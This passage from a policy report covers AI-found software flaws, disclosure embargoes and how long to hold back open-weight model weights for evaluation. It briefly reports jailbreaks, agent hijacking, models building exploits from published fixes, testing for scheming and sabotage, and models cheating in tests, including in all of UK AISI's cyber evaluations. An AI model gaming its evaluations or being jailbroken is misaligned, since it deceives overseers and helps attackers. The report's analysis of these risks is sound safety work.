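VulnCheck reached a harsher result from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 5,276 findings remained after VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, and 193 had not yet been reported.

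Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains most of the difference between VulnCheck's count of 217 fixed flaws and Anthropic's count of 629. Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". VulnCheck's number is almost certainly too low, since its own *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the public totals omit flaws Glasswing's partners fix quietly in their own products.

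Even by the larger count, maintainers had patched only 12% of the reported flaws. Some delay is normal, since many of the reports were recent. But Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, and even if all 629 patches were for those, 61% of those 1,596 flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some were probably false alarms or not worth fixing, because maintainers had asked to receive 1,129 of the reports without waiting for validation.

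Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and about 3 a day were patched. Maintainers also received Z.ai's long list of flaws during this period.

### Anthropic's explanation

In *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked" on people who can check its findings. Its staff and contractors had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by early October. The company considers the number of patches a lagging measure because patches take a long time to create. It tries to include a suggested fix with each report and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

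That is a fair defence of the low number of fixes, but a weaker one of the burden on maintainers. Anthropic's new OSS Scanner lets projects request findings and do their own checking, which moves the bottleneck from Anthropic to volunteers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were low-severity and 9 were awaiting assessment.

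These results are consistent with the 94.2% accuracy on Anthropic's dashboard, because that figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and includes real bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. Curl's experience is more relevant to a maintainer deciding whether to join, although it is only one project.

Supplying fixes along with reports may help. The security company Trail of Bits runs a similar programme covering 70 codebases. It lists 2,036 potential bugs reported and 466 fixes merged, or 23%. That share is nearly twice Anthropic's, but the projects and kinds of bugs may differ too much for a fair comparison.

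### When the finder doesn't enforce its deadline

Garrity reports in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that by June 2026 Anthropic had left ten flaws unpublished past its own 90-day deadline. In November the company acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still overdue for publication and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

The leniency is understandable, because publishing many unpatched flaws at once could hurt a lot of people. But a deadline that the finder doesn't enforce puts little pressure on anyone, and the secrecy it extends may not last. VulnCheck found that findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Some may be repeats among Anthropic's own findings, but others show that people find the same flaws independently. For example, the company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the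 encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

Some maintainers have concluded that flaws found with AI aren't worth hiding. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a message in which Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others can easily find anything a language model has found. The Linux kernel's developers have since adopted this approach. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that, under rules that arrived with Linux 7.4, such flaws go through the public process without an embargo. Curl has made a narrower change and now takes reports of low and medium severity only in public.

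Fox (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* on behalf of the Linux company Red Hat that AI's speed cannot override the need for a process based on people and trust. Curl's rule of saving embargoes for flaws that could do serious damage seems a sensible middle course, because embargoes take up maintainers' time. The kernel's rule makes more sense the more often attackers find the same flaws, but nobody can directly measure how often that happens.

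### Disclosing flaws in AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes similar arrangements for AI. It recommends standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and better ways to share a report with everyone the flaw affects. Sharing matters because a flaw may affect models from several companies. For example, one jailbreak that KELA used on DeepSeek R1 had first worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

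For a hosted model, coordinated disclosure could work even better than for ordinary software, because users don't have to install the fix. But a good fix may be harder to find, because blocking one wording of a jailbreak often leaves others that still work.

The developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Ordinary software has a similar problem with users who never update, but most of those users would benefit from updating because the flaw puts them at risk. Attackers would rather keep a model they can jailbreak, and waiting 90 days to publish the jailbreak doesn't give them a reason to replace it.

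Agent hijacking is closer to an ordinary software flaw, because it harms the model's own users, who will probably install a fix. An embargo would give the developer time to prepare a better model and give companies using the current model time to restrict what their assistants can do.

An embargo on a jailbreak could still give hosting companies time to add filters and let the developer correct its next model. If someone had reported the DeepSeek V3.2 jailbreak privately, DeepSeek could have trained V4 Pro to resist it before publishing the weights.

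## Which delays before a weights release the evidence supports

A software embargo usually ends with a fix, but nobody can fix a model that people have already downloaded. A delay before a weights release therefore only postpones the harm unless the developer uses it to change the model or cancel the release, or defenders use it to prepare.

### Where the software comparison breaks down

The comparison with vulnerability disclosure works best when defenders get a model before everyone else. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models release policies mathematically and notes that such a head start has the same structure as the disclosure deadlines analysed by Arora, Telang and Xu. The protection that defenders install takes the place of the vendor's patch, and the risk that attackers get a comparable model elsewhere replaces the risk that they find a secret flaw themselves.

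Delaying a weights release does less harm, in one respect, than delaying disclosure of a software flaw. The flaw is already on users' computers when somebody finds it, so keeping it secret leaves them exposed to anyone else who finds it, whereas unreleased weights expose nobody unless someone steals them.

But a deadline puts less pressure on a developer that is holding back its own weights. Project Zero can publish a flaw whether or not the vendor is ready, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry. The developer sets its own deadline and can release the weights on schedule whatever the tests show, so the pressure to hurry falls on the evaluators.

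Preparation also helps only once it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment with security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A hold that gives maintainers enough time to write patches may therefore still be too short to protect users.

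### What holds of 7 to 45 days would have achieved

The eight releases compared earlier give a rough idea of how long a hold would need to be. The calculation assumes that evaluators had access from the hosted release and took as long to publish as they actually did. For gpt-oss, it also assumes that OpenAI had hosted the model from 5 August 2025.

| Model | Days from hosted release to first capability evaluation | Days to first safeguard evaluation | Shortest of the four holds that covers both |
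|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 44 | 11 | 45 days |
| gpt-oss | 56 | 66 | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 | None known | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 17 | 30 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 12 | 34 | 45 days |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 25 | 30 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 34 | 46 | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 17 | None |

The next table counts how many of the eight models would have had each kind of evaluation before their weights came out.

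| Hold | Any capability evaluation | Government evaluation | Safeguard evaluation | Both capability and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 days | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 45 days | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A one-week delay would have achieved almost nothing, because CAISI's report on V4 Pro and the joint assessment of K3 each took seven days and would have appeared on the same day as the weights. Two weeks, the length of Z.ai's hold, would not have been long enough to complete both kinds of evaluation for any model. Extending the hold from 14 to 30 days would have added three safeguard evaluations but no capability evaluations. Only the 45-day hold would have given most of the models a government evaluation before their weights were released.

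Shifting the evaluation dates by a day or two changes these counts. A 45-day hold would have covered both kinds of evaluation for six models instead of four if every evaluation had come two days sooner, and for three if every evaluation had come a day later. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, the two models in the table with the strongest hacking abilities, each had an evaluation that came about a day after the 45-day limit.

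The assumption about access is the weakest. CAISI downloaded V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 before testing them, and METR tested a copy of R1 on another company's servers. If they had needed to wait for the public weights, a longer hold would have delayed their reports by the same number of days, leaving the gap between release and evaluation unchanged.

Evaluators could work faster or slower than assumed. The K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot's announced release date and covered only a selection of tests, which suggests that a firm date can make evaluators hurry. A long delay might slow them down.

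Developers also need time to act on the results. If retraining a model and checking it again takes two weeks, a 45-day hold leaves evaluators only 31 days. Results from both kinds of evaluation would then have arrived in time for only two of the eight models.

### Evaluator access and fixed holds

Letting evaluators use the hosted model from the first day takes very little effort from the developer. The main problem is that hosted access may not be enough. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* said the institute would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once K3's weights were public. AISI's usual tests therefore had to wait for the weights, even though anyone could already use K3 through Moonshot's service. Developers could solve this by giving trusted evaluators the weights privately at launch.

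Access doesn't guarantee a quick evaluation either, since UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro through the API and still took 46 days. Evaluators would also need a standing set of tests.

A reassuring test result is only a weak reason to end a hold, although an alarming one is a good reason to extend it. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic admitted that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Models also sometimes cheat in tests, and UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

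A fixed hold is easy for developers to announce and for outsiders to check, and evaluators and defenders can plan around it. But a developer can wait for the hold to end without learning or changing anything. Holds would be more useful if developers said beforehand what result would extend them, which none of the developers of these eight models did publicly. Commey similarly recommends tying early access for defenders to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date.

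A fixed hold for every model would also be wasteful, because developers release far more open-weight models than government evaluators could test thoroughly. A better rule would require a hold only for models that might exceed the best existing open-weight model in a dangerous skill. Developers can usually identify these models through their own early tests, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

### An externally reviewed worst-case test

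OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss avoids one weakness of ordinary evaluations, because its results don't depend on safeguards that users can remove. Thinking Machines took a similar approach with Inkling, an open-weight model it released in 2026. It retrained the model to bring out its worst capabilities and gave four outside organisations early access:

- FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks.
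- Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.
- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide.

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's version of this approach compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, a baseline that keeps changing, and had no external oversight. The objection about oversight is slightly too strong, since METR and others reviewed the method, though not the release decision. Thinking Machines also compared its model with existing open-weight models and made the final decision itself.

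Developers could largely meet this objection by showing their threshold for release to an outside reviewer who can publish an opinion beforehand. Rivals are harder to deal with. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability to gpt-oss within weeks, without comparable tests.

Even so, a worst-case test is probably the best use of a delay. It is the only one of these options that directly measures what people could do with the weights after changing them, and the developer can run it before launching the model at all.

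### When withholding hurts defenders more than attackers

A delay can also backfire by shutting out defenders while sophisticated attackers still get access. Commey considers how withholding a model affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, copy a hosted model by training on its answers or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't do these things, and ordinary defenders, such as volunteer maintainers and small organisations, often can't either.

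In the mathematical model, each group gets an adequate substitute after a random time. The rate λ is the average number of times this would happen per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Let q be how useful the model is to the group. Releasing it immediately raises the group's expected capability at time t by

gain = q × e^(−λt)

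The table uses Commey's baseline rates and gives all three groups the same usefulness, q = 1.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait for a substitute | Gain from release, after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | About 1 |

Withholding a model's weights hurts defenders more than sophisticated attackers if the model is equally useful to both and the attackers find substitutes faster. In the extreme case, the attacker is a state that already has a comparable model, so withholding the weights doesn't slow it down but may deprive its victims of a tool.

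The result reverses if defenders have better alternatives than attackers. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected capability as to defenders'. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Opportunistic attackers gain most from a release because they have no alternative. The attacker in Taiwan who turned to models with their safeguards removed after other models refused seems to fit this description at least partly. So the finding about sophisticated attackers is not a general argument for releasing weights.

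To weigh all these effects together, Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access won in from 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges to 32.3% with wide ones. Its share also rose from 2.5% in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

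Open weights with safeguards did well in the model, even on the assumption that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, because casual misusers may not bother. It now seems less safe to assume that casual misusers will be put off, because anyone can download a copy with the safeguards already removed.

Commey's logic is sound, but nobody has measured its most important inputs, including how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. Developers therefore can't yet use it to judge whether withholding a particular model would backfire.

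### Early access for defenders

Commey also calculates the chance that early access pays off. Defenders must install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the hold lasts τ years, then

P(defenders finish in time) = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute. The rest is the chance that at least one of the two happens before the hold ends.

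Commey's baseline value for μ is 2.5, which means defenders need 146 days on average. The other column uses 60 days, about how long organisations take to fix serious flaws according to Edgescan. Both columns use Commey's rate of 0.95 for attackers.

| Hold | Defenders need 146 days on average | Defenders need 60 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | 11% |
| 14 days | 9% | 20% |
| 30 days | 18% | 38% |
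| 45 days | 25% | 50% |

The rates are illustrative, but at these rates a two-week head start is too short for most defenders. The attackers' speed hardly matters over such short periods. If attackers found substitutes in six months on average instead of about a year, the 50% in the last row would fall only to 47%.

The people who usually get early access are also not the ones who most need protection. A browser maker with a large security team can make good use of a few weeks, but a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers. The backlog of repairs from Project Glasswing illustrates the problem.

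In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and prioritises flaws found using AI and passes them on to government and critical infrastructure defenders. The clearinghouse could make early access more useful, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

### Staged release and tiered openness

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI published smaller versions first and released the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey.

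Thinking Machines proposes stages such as monitored API access, retraining on the company's servers and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Z.ai also called its plan for GLM-5.3 "a staged approach to release", according to a press report reproduced by traeai. However, it had scheduled the last stage for two weeks later.

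A staged release lets a developer stop before the irreversible step of publishing the weights. But users in the early stages know that the company can monitor them, and someone planning an attack may wait for the weights. Good behaviour during those stages is therefore limited evidence of how people will use the model once the weights are public.

Long stages can also become pointless, because open-weight models now often match closed ones in less than the 264 days that GPT-2's staged release took. Thinking Machines recognises that stages must move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. Its release of Inkling was not a hard test of the approach, because the model was not among the most capable.

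Under tiered openness, release conditions become stricter as models become more capable. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should open a model only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. In their other article, Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

One dishonest or careless recipient could leak restricted weights, as happened with Stable Diffusion before its public release. Licences don't solve this problem either. *Beyond the Binary* mentions that Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes despite a ban in the licence. Tiers are therefore more convincing as a way to decide which models need a delay than as a way to share dangerous weights safely. Even that use requires thresholds, and companies have not agreed on any.

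### The lag behind closed models as warning time

If closed models reach a dangerous level of ability first, defenders can treat this as a warning that open ones will follow, and might not need the developer of an open-weight model to give them extra time. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report from 2024, suggested using leading closed models as an early indicator. Organisations that commented on the lag between closed and open models gave estimates from about six months to a year and a half.

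More recent estimates are shorter. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It described this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a model almost seven months older on simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks.

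In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this figure in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

The two estimates are closer than they look because Epoch AI counted back from October, when it did the analysis, while UK AISI counted between the models' release dates. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by UK AISI's method its lag would be only about four or five months.

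The lag in general ability is shorter still. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Even four months is much longer than any of the holds considered here. By Commey's formula, defenders with four months of early access would have a 50% chance of finishing in time if they needed 146 days on average, and a 78% chance if they needed 60 days. These four months also don't depend on the goodwill of Z.ai or Moonshot.

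But defenders have to use it, and the Glasswing backlog suggests that they often can't do so fast enough.

The lag also depends on open-weight developers staying behind. If one of their models became the best at hacking, there would be no warning. The estimates from UK AISI and Epoch AI cover only hacking. In biology, preparation involves measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which may take much longer to put in place than a software patch.

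### The case for immediate release

There are several good arguments for releasing weights immediately. One is that a hold delays safety research that is impossible without weights, including some of the work of UK AISI's own Model Transparency team.

Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company after commercial models had refused to help. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks costs $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. However, V4 Pro is less capable, and attackers can save the same money. Lambert argues that open models provide balance between attack and defence.

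Commey suggests two ways to help defenders without releasing weights to everyone. Incident responders could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or companies could offer them an emergency mode with fewer refusals. These would help large organisations, but probably not the many small projects that also need to find their own flaws.

One argument for open weights is that they increase competition by freeing customers from depending on a few companies. Meta claimed that developers could run its largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of GPT-4o. A company that sells access to a closed model profits from withholding the weights, so its reasons for doing so may not be purely about safety. A company that releases weights openly can also have a commercial motive, because it can gain users even if misuse harms other people.

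Finally, a developer's rivals may not delay their own releases. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agrees with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. If a rival publishes an equally capable model 20 days into a 45-day delay, the delay keeps that capability from attackers for only 20 days.

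These arguments are strong against withholding a model for a year but much weaker against delaying it a few weeks. Most researchers lose little by waiting 45 days for the weights, and the company can sell hosted access in the meantime. Rivals matter less when a model is more capable than any earlier open-weight model, because nobody else has published an equally capable one yet.

For such a model, the evidence best supports a delay of 30 to 45 days, if evaluators get the weights on the first day and the developer says publicly what result would stop the release. A developer that can't meet those conditions gains little from waiting. For a model clearly weaker than existing open-weight ones, immediate release is reasonable.

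### What the law requires

Legal duties differ by jurisdiction, but they focus mostly on transparency. In June 2026 Zhang described the EU's AI Act as imposing documentation and transparency obligations on developers. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code advises developers to put core safety measures in place before release, whether or not they publish the weights. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, the code emphasises safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks.

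A review by Özcan and colleagues found that the US had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models in July 2025. The federal government's AI Action Plan, published that month, supported such models. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they govern and reduce risks. According to Zhang, governments have so far mainly required disclosure rather than particular technical measures. Zhang also notes that government bodies recognise restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for restricting it.

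China's Interim Measures of 2023 apply to AI services offered to the public. According to Commey, they impose duties on content, data, privacy, labelling and incidents. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Özcan and colleagues point out that the Measures put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities.

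None of these sources describes a legal duty in the EU, California or China to have an independent body test a model before its weights come out. The Chinese rules could even discourage companies from delaying a weights release. They regulate public services, so a company that hosts a model for Chinese users before releasing its weights takes on duties that it would apparently avoid by publishing only the weights.
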